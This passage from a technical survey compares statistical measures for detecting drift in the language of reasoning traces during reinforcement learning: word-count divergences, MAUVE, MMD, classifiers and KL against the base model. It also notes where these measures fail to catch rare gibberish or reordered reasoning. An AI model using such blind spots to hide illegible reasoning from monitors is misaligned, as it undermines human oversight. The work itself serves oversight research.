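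The table applies these measures to three invented changes between two corpora of a million words each, with *a* = 0.5. The second row is the earlier example, in which the use of "pivot" triples.

| Word | Count before | Count after | JS contribution (millionths of a nat) | G² | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 50,000 | 55,000 | 60 | 251 | 0.10 | 16.3 |
| "pivot" | 100 | 300 | 26 | 105 | 1.10 | 9.5 |
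| a rare word | 0 | 5 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 2.40 | 1.6 |

The log-odds ratio alone ranks the rare word first, based on only five occurrences. In the Senate speeches, it also ranked obscure terms highly, such as the stem of "bankruptcy", while the plain difference in shares favoured "to" and "the". The z-score penalises words with few occurrences, so it ranks the rare word last. G² is essentially the Jensen–Shannon contribution scaled by the amount of text (about 4n times the contribution for two corpora of n words each), so the two measures rank words in almost the same order.

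Three of the four measures rank "the" first, but a reader looking for odd vocabulary would care more about "pivot". A useful word list therefore needs each word's z-score or G², to show whether chance could easily explain the change, and its log-odds ratio, to show how large the change is.

Monroe and colleagues advise against deleting common function words before counting, partly because this would remove words like "her", which matters in a debate about abortion. Keeping function words is also useful for reasoning traces, because a model that drifts into terse notes may begin by dropping "the" and "that".

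### What sequences add

The phrases "25 minus 2" and "2 minus 25" have identical word counts, so detecting that the Llama model had reversed its subtraction requires counting word pairs and noticing "minus 25" where "minus 2" would be normal. Counting three-word sequences would also pick up the model's habit of starting sentences with "The number of", which is hard to see from separate counts of three common words.

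If "pivot" triples in frequency, "we pivot" will probably triple too, so counting the pair adds no new information. Dunning's test uses the statistic G² to check whether a pair is more common than its separate words would predict, by comparing how often the second word follows the first with how often it follows any other word. On about 32,000 words of financial text from a Swiss bank, the test picked out standard English phrases and financial jargon. Running it on traces from each checkpoint would show which phrases had become fixed during training.

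Counts of short sequences still miss much of a trace's structure. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) shuffled the lines of ordinary written reasoning from a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning, then had the model answer from the shuffled text. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 92.6% to 81.6%. Shuffling lines doesn't change the word counts or any two- or three-word sequence within a line. A model could in principle start ordering its steps in a way no person would, and n-gram counts would barely change.

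### What counts as new

Reinforcement learning doesn't normally add entries to a model's token list. The Qwen3.5 models that Zhang and colleagues trained have the same list of about 248,000 entries before and after training. So a "new token" in a drifted trace must be new in some other sense.

A "new token" may be a word that the model has built from familiar pieces and that never occurs in the reference corpus. It may also be an unseen sequence of existing words, such as "synergy customizing illusions" from o3, or a familiar word in new contexts, which can be a sign that its meaning has shifted. To find words of this last kind, one can count each word's neighbours in both corpora and compare the two sets of counts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures meaning only indirectly, because a word can change its meaning and keep its neighbours.

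Unseen words are the easiest to count, but their number rises with the amount of text even when the writing has not changed. Under Heaps' law, the number of distinct words in a text of N words is roughly proportional to N^β, with β below 1. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the r-th most common word is proportional to r^(−γ), which gives β = 1/γ. Gerlach and colleagues use γ = 1.77 for English books, so β is about 0.56, and doubling the length of a corpus raises the number of distinct words by nearly half.

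This is a serious problem for measures that compare vocabularies as sets. The Jaccard distance is the share of all distinct words that only one of the two texts contains. Shade and Altmann (2023), in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, show that if one text is h times as long as the other, the distance is at least

(h^β − 1) / (h^β + 1)

even when both come from the same source. For English books, this minimum is about 0.19 when one text is twice as long and 0.57 when it is ten times as long. Collecting more text doesn't help, because the bound depends only on the ratio of the lengths. A model whose traces doubled in length during training would seem to have acquired a new vocabulary. Cutting both corpora to the same number of words removes this minimum, though two equal samples will still differ in their rare words.

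Good–Turing estimation gives a baseline for the rate of unseen words. The last word counted in a reference corpus is new only if it occurs nowhere else in the corpus. Any occurrence could have been counted last, so the chance that the next word will be new is about n₁/N, where n₁ is the number of words that occur exactly once and N is the total word count. If a million-word reference corpus has 10,000 words that occur once, the rate is 1%, and a 1,000-word trace from an unchanged model should contain about ten unseen words. A trace of the same length with fifteen unseen words after training would have about five more than expected.

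The estimate assumes that words occur independently, which isn't true in traces. If a problem mentions a character called Priyanka, the name may occur twenty times in one trace and nowhere else, so it isn't counted in n₁. A more reliable baseline comes from sampling the base model's traces on held-out prompts and counting the words that don't appear in its traces on the other prompts.

### A vocabulary with no human counterpart

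Ramji and colleagues gave models a reasoning vocabulary with no human meaning, which is further than drift is likely to go. They added 64 reserved tokens to the token list and trained models to write up to 128 of them in place of a written explanation. During part of the warm-up, the model was given a normal explanation while it produced the abstract tokens, but it had to answer from the question and the abstract tokens alone. Reinforcement learning then rewarded sequences that led to good answers. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% on MATH-500 and averaged 144 tokens per problem, including the answer. The version that reasoned in words scored 92.6% and averaged 1,671.

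Every measure based on word counts reaches its limit when this text is compared with human text. All the words are new, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is ln 2, and the KL divergence with the model's text first is infinite. Random tokens would give the same values, and the values would not change however much the code changed during training. Comparison with an earlier checkpoint still works well, because 64 token types are easy to count accurately.

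The warm-up began with abstract tokens drawn uniformly at random, but their usage changed during reinforcement learning. By the end of training, one token was far more common than the others and the frequencies resembled Zipf's law. Natural languages also follow Zipf's law, but a Zipf-like curve does not show that a person could read the text. The curve can also stay nearly the same while the vocabulary changes. Gerlach and colleagues show that the curves for English books from 1850, 1900 and 1950 are almost indistinguishable, even though individual words such as "ship" and "genetic" changed rank considerably.

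The order of the abstract tokens also mattered. Shuffling them lowered the MATH-500 score from 90.6% to 82.8%, although the single-token counts stayed the same. That drop of 7.8 points compares with 4.2 points before reinforcement learning. Someone who tracked only single-token frequencies would have seen the model come to prefer one token but missed its growing dependence on token order.

Entropy, like the Zipf curve, ignores which words a text uses. A small, informal experiment used it to test whether reinforcement learning leads models to compress their reasoning. If each token carried more information, the entropy of the token frequencies should rise. Instead, it was about 0.7 bits lower in the traces of a Qwen3-4B model trained with reinforcement learning than in those of an instruction-tuned version prompted to think before answering. That is like drawing from a vocabulary about 1.6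 times smaller. Qwen3-8B's traces also had lower entropy than its final answers and the base model's continuations.

The experimenter regards this as weak evidence against compression. Text written for users contains varied adjectives and other decoration that raises entropy without conveying much, and training may remove this first and compress the reasoning only later. Entropy would then fall before it rose, but the experimenter could not find a public series of checkpoints to test this. Token frequencies also give only an upper limit on the information in a text. A model reciting a memorised book would score fairly high, although each word would be predictable from the ones before. Entropy is also limited as a measure of drift because plain English and a strange private jargon can have the same value.

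### Divergence without drift

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measured between two samples from the same source gives a no-drift baseline, which is easy to estimate. Gerlach and colleagues show that an entropy computed from N words is too low by about V/2N on average, where V is the number of distinct words. If each sample has a million words and there are 20,000 distinct words, each sample's entropy is too low by about 0.010 nats. The midpoint's entropy is computed from all two million words, so it is too low by only about 0.005 nats. The divergence is the midpoint's entropy minus the average of the sample entropies, so it is too high by about V/4N, or 0.005 nats.

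Tripling the frequency of "pivot" contributes 0.000026 nats, nearly 200 times less. But the entropy error is only about 0.014 bits, so sampling error would explain little of the 0.7-bit gap between the Qwen models unless the samples were very small.

The formula V/4N is only approximate when many words are rare. It adds 0.25/N for every word in the vocabulary, but a word that occurs just once in the two samples combined always adds about 0.35/N. More importantly, V grows with the sample size. By Heaps' law, ten times as much text would contain about 73,000 distinct words instead of 20,000, so the spurious divergence would fall from 0.005 to 0.0018 nats, rather than to the 0.0005 expected if V stayed fixed. In simulations with word frequencies from Google Books, Gerlach and colleagues found that samples of about 100,000 words from a single source had a divergence of around 0.1 on a scale from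 0 to 1. Even for yearly collections of about a billion words, sampling error made up roughly 10% of the measured change.

Counting pairs increases this sampling error. If a million-word corpus contains 300,000 distinct pairs, the same formula gives 0.075 nats of divergence from sampling alone. *When do finite sample effects significantly affect entropy estimates?* gives a method for deciding how long the counted sequences can be. For each length, the method fits a power law to the rare end of the frequency distribution and uses it to estimate the error, stopping when the error passes a threshold such as 10% of the entropy.

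The simplest correction adds V/2N back to each entropy. Gerlach and colleagues tested it along with two more elaborate corrections. All three reduced the error, but with realistic word frequencies the error still shrank slowly as the samples grew. For practical use they suggest a different divergence, which replaces the entropy with 1 − Σ P(w)². Each word then contributes a quarter of the squared difference between its shares of the two texts, and the sampling error falls in proportion to 1/N.

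That suggestion works poorly for measuring drift in rare words, though it makes sense for tracking English over two centuries. The change in "the" shown in the table contributes 2.3 times as much as the change in "pivot" under the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence, and 625 times as much under the squared version. The squared version's error shrinks faster because it gives almost no weight to the rare words that cause the error.

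A permutation baseline measures the error directly. The analyst pools the traces from both checkpoints, assigns them at random to two groups of the original sizes, computes the divergence between the groups, and repeats this a thousand times. The average is the no-drift baseline, and the share of random divergences at least as large as the real one is a p-value. Gerlach and colleagues describe a version that draws single words from the pooled corpus. For reasoning traces this would set the baseline too low, because the same word tends to recur within a trace. If a model that uses "pivot" writes it ten times in the same trace, 100 and 300 occurrences amount to only 10 and 30 separate choices, and G² should be about 10 instead of 105. Moving whole traces between the groups keeps these repeated words together. Since both checkpoints answered the same prompts, swapping traces only within a prompt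 is better still, because each group then keeps the same mix of problems.

When there are many checkpoints, another way to separate drift from noise is to plot the divergence between pairs of checkpoints against the number of training steps between them. Gerlach and colleagues compared English books from different years and found that the average divergence was roughly a constant plus a term that grew with the square of the gap in years. They attribute the constant to sampling and changes of topic, and the growing term to words that steadily became more or less common. In a plot of checkpoints, the constant could likewise be read as noise and the growing term as drift.

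### Testing thousands of words at once

Testing 20,000 unchanged words at the 1% level produces about 200 false alarms. If the test flags 500 words after training, as many as two in five may be false alarms, and it is easy to invent an explanation for any of them.

Rare words make the problem worse. The word in the table that went from zero to five occurrences has a G² of 6.9, just enough to be significant at the 1% level. But if nothing has changed, each occurrence is equally likely to fall in either corpus, and all five will land in the same one about 6% of the time. Moore's *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* compares the log-likelihood test with Fisher's exact test, which calculates such probabilities directly. The bell-curve tests that Dunning wanted to replace are much worse. For a word expected 0.1 times in a short text, they overstate the significance of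 seeing it at all by a factor of 40.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 1% level by the number of words tested. With 20,000 words, G² must then exceed about 25, and the value for "pivot" is well above that if its occurrences are independent. The looser Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the words on the final list, which is often enough when the list is only a starting point for reading the traces.

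Random relabelling can account for both the number of words tested and their tendency to cluster. The analyst records the largest G² for any word in each relabelling. A word whose G² under the true labels is higher than 99% of these maxima is unlikely to have scored that high by chance. In a very large corpus, though, a word whose rate has changed by 1% may also pass this test, so the size of the change still matters.

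### Adding up probabilities instead of counts

Part of the noise in a word count comes from sampling the text. Suppose a model gives some token a 1% chance at each of 1,000 positions. The token will occur ten times on average, but the count will typically differ from ten by about three. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can add up the token's probability over those positions and get exactly ten. The sum also includes the token's probability at positions where the model could have written it but didn't.

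Zhang and colleagues used such expected counts in October 2026 to compare two versions of Qwen3.5-9B. Both were trained with reinforcement learning, but one was also trained to predict, before starting a task, where it was likely to go wrong. Each version attempted the same held-out coding problems eight times. For every token, they added up the probability each version gave it at each position in that version's own text, then divided by the number of attempts.

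The additional objective made some whole classes of tokens more common and others less common. Function words such as "the" and "to" rose by 8.6 expected tokens per attempt, and planning words such as "we" and "need" by 3.7. Mathematical notation fell by 6.7, punctuation by 4.3, digits by 4.1 and variable names by 3.0. The total changed by only 0.6, so longer text doesn't explain the shift. Attempts across the study averaged about 500 tokens, so a reader of one attempt would be unlikely to notice the extra function words. Stripping out formulas before counting would have hidden a large part of the change.

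As a check, Zhang and colleagues scored both versions on the same text, first using one version's attempts and then the other's. Across 801 common tokens, the two estimates of each token's shift had a correlation of 0.998. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about their classes of words, because the second-largest increase, 5.9 tokens, belongs to a residual group of words that fit none of the classes. Their analysis also excludes positions where the next token was almost certain, which left only 42% of positions. A phrase that training had made automatic could therefore be left out of the count.

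Expected counts remove only the noise from drawing each token. Different traces still give different totals, and once a model has happened to write "pivot", it may become more likely to write it again, so the clustering remains. With a single training run of each kind, it is unclear how much two runs of the same method would differ. For n-grams and words made of several tokens, the calculation needs probabilities for continuations that the model never wrote, so the model has to be run again on each one. Outside researchers who can see a model's traces but not its probabilities have to count words instead.

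## MAUVE and other comparisons based on text embeddings

Comparing word counts misses the similarity between "try another approach" and "do this differently" because they share no words. Embeddings can capture it. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, and similar texts tend to get similar lists. Each list is a point in space, so two corpora can be compared as two sets of points. The best-known measure of this kind is MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 for web pages, news and stories. The main alternatives are maximum mean discrepancy and classifier tests.

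### How MAUVE works

MAUVE takes a set of human texts and a set of model texts and gives a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the sets are more alike. The steps are:

1. Embed every text. By default, the language model GPT-2 large reads the text, and its internal representation of the last token becomes the embedding.
2. Reduce the number of dimensions, keeping the directions in which the embeddings vary most.
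3. Pool the two sets and group the points into k clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. The default in the 2021 paper is k = 500.
4. Count the share of human texts in each cluster, which gives a histogram P, and the share of model texts, which gives Q.
5. For a series of weights λ between 0 and 1, mix the histograms to get R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and plot the point

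( exp(−c · KL(Q ‖ R)), exp(−c · KL(P ‖ R)) )

6. Take the area under the curve that these points trace.

The constant c only sets the scale, and its default is 5. The first coordinate is low when the model often writes things that people rarely write, and the second is low when the model rarely writes things that people often write. When λ is ½, the average of the two KL divergences is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

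Suppose there are only three clusters. The human texts fall into them in the proportions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the model texts in the proportions (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The equal mixture is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so

KL(Q ‖ R) = 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.0288 nats
KL(P ‖ R) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.0305 nats

Multiplying by −5 and exponentiating gives the point (0.87, 0.86). Repeating this for other values of λ gives the whole curve, and the area under it is about 0.95.

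### Validation on GPT-2's writing

Pillutla and colleagues used three writing tasks. GPT-2 continued web pages from their first 35 tokens, a model called Grover wrote news articles from headlines and other details, and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on stories continued stories from their first 50 tokens. They compared 5,000 model texts with the human originals for each setting.

In the first test, MAUVE reproduced known differences in quality. A model that always picks the most probable next token gets stuck repeating itself, and web pages GPT-2 wrote this way scored 0.02. Sampling from all possible tokens gave 0.88, and nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, gave 0.94. With nucleus sampling, the score also rose with model size, from 0.878 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.940 for the largest.

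In a test of MAUVE, 214 crowd-workers compared pairs of continuations drawn from human writers and eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method. The rank correlation between MAUVE and the workers' judgements was 0.952 for how human-like the text was, 0.857 for how sensible it was and 0.810 for how interesting it was. A common alternative, which compares how predictable the texts are to another language model, reached 0.810, 0.738 and 0.643 respectively.

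With eight combinations to rank, 0.952 means that only two pairs of neighbours can have swapped places. The agreement is good, but the set of models is small and they differ a lot in quality. Readers may also still be able to tell model text from human text when the score is high. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* that the workers rated human continuations far above those of the best model.

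### Why it works, and what it misses

MAUVE is defined using distributions over texts but computed from distributions over clusters. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) point out in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* that the KL divergence between two distributions over texts equals the divergence between their cluster histograms plus the average divergence within clusters. MAUVE leaves out the within-cluster term. If a model reworded all its texts but each stayed in the same cluster, the score would not change.

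Pimentel and colleagues then tested why MAUVE agrees with human judgements. They computed several divergences both from clusters and from simple models of five-word sequences. All the divergences agreed better with the crowd-workers when computed from clusters. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and KL(Q ‖ P) did slightly better than MAUVE's own area under the curve. They concluded that MAUVE works because of the clusters, and that the new divergence is unnecessary.

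In their follow-up, Pillutla and colleagues replied that the embeddings matter more than the clusters. They replaced the clustering with other methods, such as counting each point's nearest neighbours, and got almost the same rankings. When they instead replaced only the embeddings, measuring similarity by shared three-token sequences, the correlation with judgements of human-likeness fell from 0.857 to 0.500. These are worst-case figures that allow for random variation in the scores, so they are lower than those from 2021. The reply is convincing because the five-word models had removed both the embeddings and the clusters. The follow-up also supports part of the criticism, since nearly all the divergences it tested ranked the models identically. For someone studying reasoning traces, the choice of embedding model therefore matters much more than the choice of divergence.

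The default embeddings can miss changes that matter for language drift. Pimentel and colleagues compared 2,500 human web pages with 2,500 others that they had altered. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" hardly changed the result, though counting how often each word appears would reveal the deletion. The altered pages still came out closer to human writing than pages by the largest GPT-2 did. Deleting all common function words, or shuffling the words, had a large effect.

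In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in human paragraphs of about 256 tokens. They compared 1,000 damaged paragraphs with 1,000 intact ones, using embeddings from GPT-2 and from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words.

| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
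|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby words, so its representation of the last token carries little information about the start of the paragraph. The MAUVE scores were very low even though only 4% of each paragraph was damaged. Every paragraph had the same kind of damage, which was enough to put the two sets into different clusters. The score therefore depends on how easily the embeddings separate the two corpora, which may have little to do with how hard the text is to read.

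He and colleagues also found that reordering sentences within a paragraph did not reliably lower the MAUVE score with either embedding model. The score did fall with a third model, ELECTRA, which learns to spot replaced words, but MAUVE then penalised missing articles very heavily. The measured size of a given drift could therefore depend heavily on the embedding model.

### Sample size and settings

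The same texts can also get different scores under different settings. In the follow-up, Pillutla and colleagues added ½ to the count in every cluster to reduce errors from empty clusters. This raised the score of the smallest GPT-2, sampling from all tokens, from 0.589 to 0.655, but the models' ranking stayed the same. In the three-cluster example, changing c from 5 to 1 would move the point from (0.87, 0.86) to (0.97, 0.97). Pillutla and colleagues advise using MAUVE only to compare models under identical settings, and reporting how much the score varies over repeated runs.

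The number of clusters involves a trade-off. With too few, different kinds of text end up together, and with too many, each cluster holds so few texts that its share is unreliable. For a close relative of MAUVE, Pillutla and colleagues prove that with n texts on each side the error is at most of the order of

(√(k/n) + k/n) · ln n + 1/k

provided the clusters are well chosen. Leaving aside constants and the logarithm, the best k grows as the cube root of n, which is only about 17 for 5,000 texts. They nevertheless defend larger values, because real texts spread unevenly over the clusters and the sampling error is then smaller than this bound suggests.

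Sampling error also keeps the score below 1 when both samples come from the same writing. It biases the Jensen–Shannon divergence upward by about V/4N, as it does for words, except that V is now the number of clusters and N the number of texts on each side. For 500 clusters and 5,000 texts, the bias is 0.025 nats. If the clusters are about equally large, two samples of the same writing would score about 0.97. The undamaged human paragraphs that He and colleagues compared scored 0.961 and 0.969, close to this estimate. GPT-2's best score of 0.94 is therefore only about 0.03 below the practical maximum.

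MAUVE is also bad at detecting rare failures. If one trace in a hundred is gibberish and lands in clusters that contain no human text, while the other traces match human writing perfectly, the score only drops from 1 to about 0.999, even without sampling error. If one trace in ten is gibberish, the score is still about 0.92.

### Applying MAUVE to reasoning traces

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used MAUVE on reasoning traces, though researchers still use it on other text. For example, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses it to compare text from models that simulate people with text that people wrote. MAUVE's default settings are poorly suited to reasoning traces.

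The first difficulty is that reasoning traces can be too long for MAUVE's default settings. According to its documentation, *Detailed API*, the official MAUVE software uses at most 1,024 tokens of each text by default. Qwen3-8B's written reasoning on competition problems averaged 1,671 tokens in the experiment by Ramji and colleagues, so a trace of average length would lose more than a third of its text. Since GPT-2's embedding depends mostly on the last words of its input, the score would largely reflect the wording around the 1,024th token for long traces and the ending for shorter ones. Sullivan and Koller's models learned to stop after the answer, which changes the end of nearly every text and could alter the score drastically without any change in the reasoning.

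Subject matter can also affect the score. Pimentel and colleagues tried to predict a text's topic or author from its cluster. This worked reasonably well when they had built the clusters from texts that differed in topic or author, but not when they had built them from general web pages. Traces about geometry and traces about probability differ in topic, so k-means may well put them in different clusters, and an uneven mix of problems would then lower the score.

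Using the same problems for both corpora removes that imbalance, but it can make the corpora look more alike than they are. With 500 clusters and ten traces for each of 500 problems, k-means might form roughly one cluster per problem. The two histograms would then match however differently the traces were worded. Using many more problems than clusters, or subtracting from each embedding the average for its problem, can reduce this risk. Reading some traces from each cluster can also help show what they have in common.

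A sound comparison would use at least 1,000 problems that people have solved in writing and sample one model trace for each. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* follows a similar plan, with one model text per human text. It leaves the prompt out of the embedding, repeats the calculation with other samples, and averages the scores.

Long traces should be cut into windows of equal length, and the human windows should be the same length. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared engineering documents by language models with documents by experts, and MAUVE scores rose considerably once the prompts specified a length. Pillutla and colleagues recommend at least 256 tokens per text and preferably 512. All windows should end the same way, for example at the end of a sentence, because the last token has so much influence. Scoring windows from the start, middle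 and end of the traces separately would show where the language has changed.

The score should be compared with a human ceiling, which is the score between two sets of human solutions, computed with the same number of texts, window length and settings. If the ceiling is 0.96 and a checkpoint scores 0.95, the score gives little evidence of drift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) includes a similar control, measuring 72 random samplings alongside 192 comparisons between different sets of user prompts.

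MAUVE normally builds new clusters for each pair of corpora, so part of the difference between two checkpoints' scores can come from the change in clusters. To follow a model through training, it would be better to build one set of clusters from the human text and the text of all the checkpoints.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares embeddings without sorting them into clusters. *TRACE* (2026) defines it as the largest difference between the average values that a single function takes on the two distributions, where the function must come from a limited family. The family depends on a kernel, k(u, v), which measures how similar two embeddings are. In practice one computes

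MMD² = mean k(human, human) + mean k(model, model) − 2 · mean k(human, model)

A common kernel is exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. MMD² is positive if texts within each corpus are more alike than texts from different corpora. If each mean leaves out comparisons of a text with itself, the estimate is zero on average when the distributions are the same, so it doesn't have the upward bias of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Single estimates still vary around zero, and a permutation test can show by how much.

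A cruder kernel is 1 for two texts in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between the histograms, which is 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.08 in the three-cluster example. Apart from a factor of four, this sum is the squared-difference divergence that Gerlach and colleagues suggested for word counts, and it likewise gives little weight to rare categories.

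MMD's smooth kernel should be better suited to slow drift than MAUVE's clusters. If training moves the embedding of every trace slightly in the same direction, only traces near the edge of a cluster change cluster, so MAUVE's histograms may hardly change, but every trace contributes to the change in MMD. MMD can still only detect drift that the embeddings capture, and it doesn't show which words changed. It can help identify traces worth reading, such as those much more similar on average to the model's corpus than to the human corpus.

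MMD also seems to have no published use on reasoning traces from 2025 or 2026. *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it to train models that write by gradually removing noise from a text. The training penalizes similarity among the model's own texts, which discourages repetitive output, and rewards similarity to the reference texts.

### Training a classifier to tell the corpora apart

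One can also train a classifier on part of each corpus and test how well it recognises the source of the remaining texts. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes this as a simple way to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. If they do, and the corpora are equally large, the classifier should be right about half the time. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that texts used for training can't also be used for testing, which is a problem when there are few, and that accuracy is a coarse statistic because it only records whether each answer is right or wrong.

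A classifier can detect changes that are too slight to notice in any one trace. In the earlier example, the word "pivot" appears in about 10% of traces before training and 26% after. A classifier that labels a trace "after" if it contains "pivot" and "before" otherwise is right 58% of the time. That is too inaccurate to judge a single trace, but on 1,000 test traces it is about five standard errors above chance. A classifier trained only on embeddings might not detect the change in this word, so it makes sense to train another on word and n-gram frequencies.

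The classifier's probabilities are more informative than its accuracy. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) shows that the classifier's odds can be converted into a likelihood ratio. If the corpora are equally large and a well-calibrated classifier gives a trace an 80% chance of coming from the model, the model is four times as likely as a person to write that trace. The logarithm of this ratio gives each trace a score, and averaging the scores over the model's traces estimates KL(π ‖ H) from samples alone. But the estimate can only be as good as the classifier, and Pillutla and colleagues warn that the odds can become meaningless when the two corpora are easy to separate.

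*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) used this test to compare models' reasoning traces with one another. Its classifier used relative n-gram frequencies to distinguish sets of traces by style. Traces from the same problem never appeared in both training and test data, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising problem details. Most comparisons between different models scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1.00 is perfect separation. Splitting one model's 360 traces in half gave a no-drift baseline of 0.45 to 0.53. With only 90 traces, the baseline was 0.36 to 0.47, so chance performance needs to be measured rather than assumed to be 0.5.

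*Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) does something similar with a language model as the classifier. Given a list of reasoning habits and two traces on the same question, the language model predicts which model wrote each trace. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) uses embeddings to measure how much one model's traces on a question vary. None of these three measures distance from human writing.

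If different models' traces are this easy to tell apart, model and human traces probably are too, perhaps even before reinforcement learning. The classifier's score would then start near 1.00 and could not rise much as the model drifted further. A classifier is likely to be more useful for comparing a checkpoint with an earlier one, where the score starts near 0.5.

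## Training experiments that measure divergence from the base model

Anyone who can run two models can calculate how much more likely one is than the other to have written a trace, which a classifier can only estimate. Researchers who study reinforcement learning usually measure drift this way, comparing a trained model with the same model before training. They have mostly found that reinforcement learning moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, which seems to conflict with the proof that only reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift.

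### Estimating the divergence

The trained model, π, writes a set of traces, and the base model then reads them. For each token, one takes

ln( π(token | text so far) / base(token | text so far) )

Summing the per-token log-ratios over a trace gives the log-ratio for the whole trace, and averaging these sums over many traces estimates KL(π ‖ base). Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, prove that the whole-trace divergence equals the sum of the expected divergences at each position. An average of 0.002 nats per token over traces of 5,000 tokens is therefore 10 nats per trace. Papers report both per-token and whole-trace figures. If training doubles the length of the traces without changing the per-token figure, the whole-trace figure doubles.

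The log-ratio of a single token is a noisy estimate of the divergence, and it is negative whenever the base model finds the token more likely than π does. If r is the base model's probability for the sampled token divided by π's, the log-ratio is k1 = −ln r, and two less noisy estimators are k2 = ½(ln r)² and k3 = r − 1 − ln r. Meng and colleagues use k3 in one of their training experiments and credit it to a 2020 blog post by John Schulman. The table applies all three estimators to the earlier two-word example, in which π writes the two words 90% and 10% of the time, the base model writes them 80% and 20% of the time, and the true divergence is 0.037 nats.

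| Estimator | Value for the common word | Value for the rarer word | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.118 | −0.693 | 0.037 | 0.24 |
| k2 | 0.007 | 0.240 | 0.030 | 0.07 |
| k3 | 0.007 | 0.307 | 0.037 | 0.09 |

k2 varies least but is biased, in this case about a sixth too low. k3 is right on average, is never negative, and has less than half the noise of k1.

But k3 works badly when the trained model has nearly stopped using a phrase that the base model still uses. If the base model uses a phrase 1% of the time and π uses it one time in a million, the true divergence is 0.010 nats, and k1 gives almost exactly that value for nearly every sample. k3 gives 0.00005 for nearly every sample and about 10,000 when the phrase appears. k3 is still correct on average, but a set of samples of ordinary size would show almost no divergence. A developer who logs only k3 could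 therefore miss the loss of variety that reinforcement learning often causes.

Adding up the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position would remove the noise that comes from the choice of token. This takes a lot of memory, since a model may have over 100,000 possible tokens at each of several thousand positions.

### What the divergence can detect

The calculation is cheap. It needs one extra pass through the base model, with no human reference text and no graders.

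The log-ratio is also more sensitive than word counts. Two copies of the same model give every token a log-ratio of zero, apart from rounding error, so the no-drift baseline is zero. The tripling of "pivot" was too small to detect above the baseline for word counts, but it adds about 130 nats to the total log-ratio over a million words, with a standard deviation of about 19 if the occurrences are independent.

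At a divergence of 0.002 nats per token, one 5,000-token trace is usually enough to tell whether the trained model or the base model wrote it, even if every sentence looks ordinary and a readability grade would show no difference. For small changes, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the divergence, so the standard deviation for one token is about 0.06, thirty times the average. Over 5,000 roughly independent tokens, however, the total averages 10 nats with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Traces by the base model would average about −10 on the same scale.

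None of this measures distance from human writing. With H again standing for the distribution of human text,

KL(π ‖ H) = KL(π ‖ base) + the average, over π's traces, of ln( base / H )

Nobody can compute the last term, and training can change it in either direction. Divergence from the base model can rise because training added a habit that no person has, or because it removed an odd habit that the base model had.

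### Most positions barely change

An average per token does not show how the change is distributed across tokens. An average of 0.002 nats could mean a tiny shift at every position or a shift of 2 nats at one position in a thousand. Meng and colleagues examined this distribution in two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that restricts updates more tightly than DAPO does. They had each model answer every problem from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, 32 times. At each position in these traces, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trained model's next-token probabilities and the base model's.

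The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the start of a trace, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

The next experiment tested whether the few changed positions accounted for the gain in accuracy. The base model wrote the trace, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two diverged by more than a threshold. The experiment was then repeated with the models' roles swapped. The results for AIME 2024 are below. The counts exclude positions where both models chose the same token.

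| Model that wrote most of the trace | Source of the swapped tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps | Tokens changed per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 8.2% | over 25% | 38 (3.9%) |
| Base | DAPO | 8.2% | over 44% | 280 (7.8%) |
| SimpleRL | Base | 25.5% | under 8.3% | 29 (5.0%) |
| DAPO | Base | 44.8% | under 8.5% | 173 (10.1%) |

The small number of swaps is more informative than the direction of these results, since swapping tokens where two models differ most is bound to make one behave like the other. On the 2025 AIME, swapping in 13 SimpleRL tokens per trace raised the base model's accuracy from about 5% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own 12.7%.

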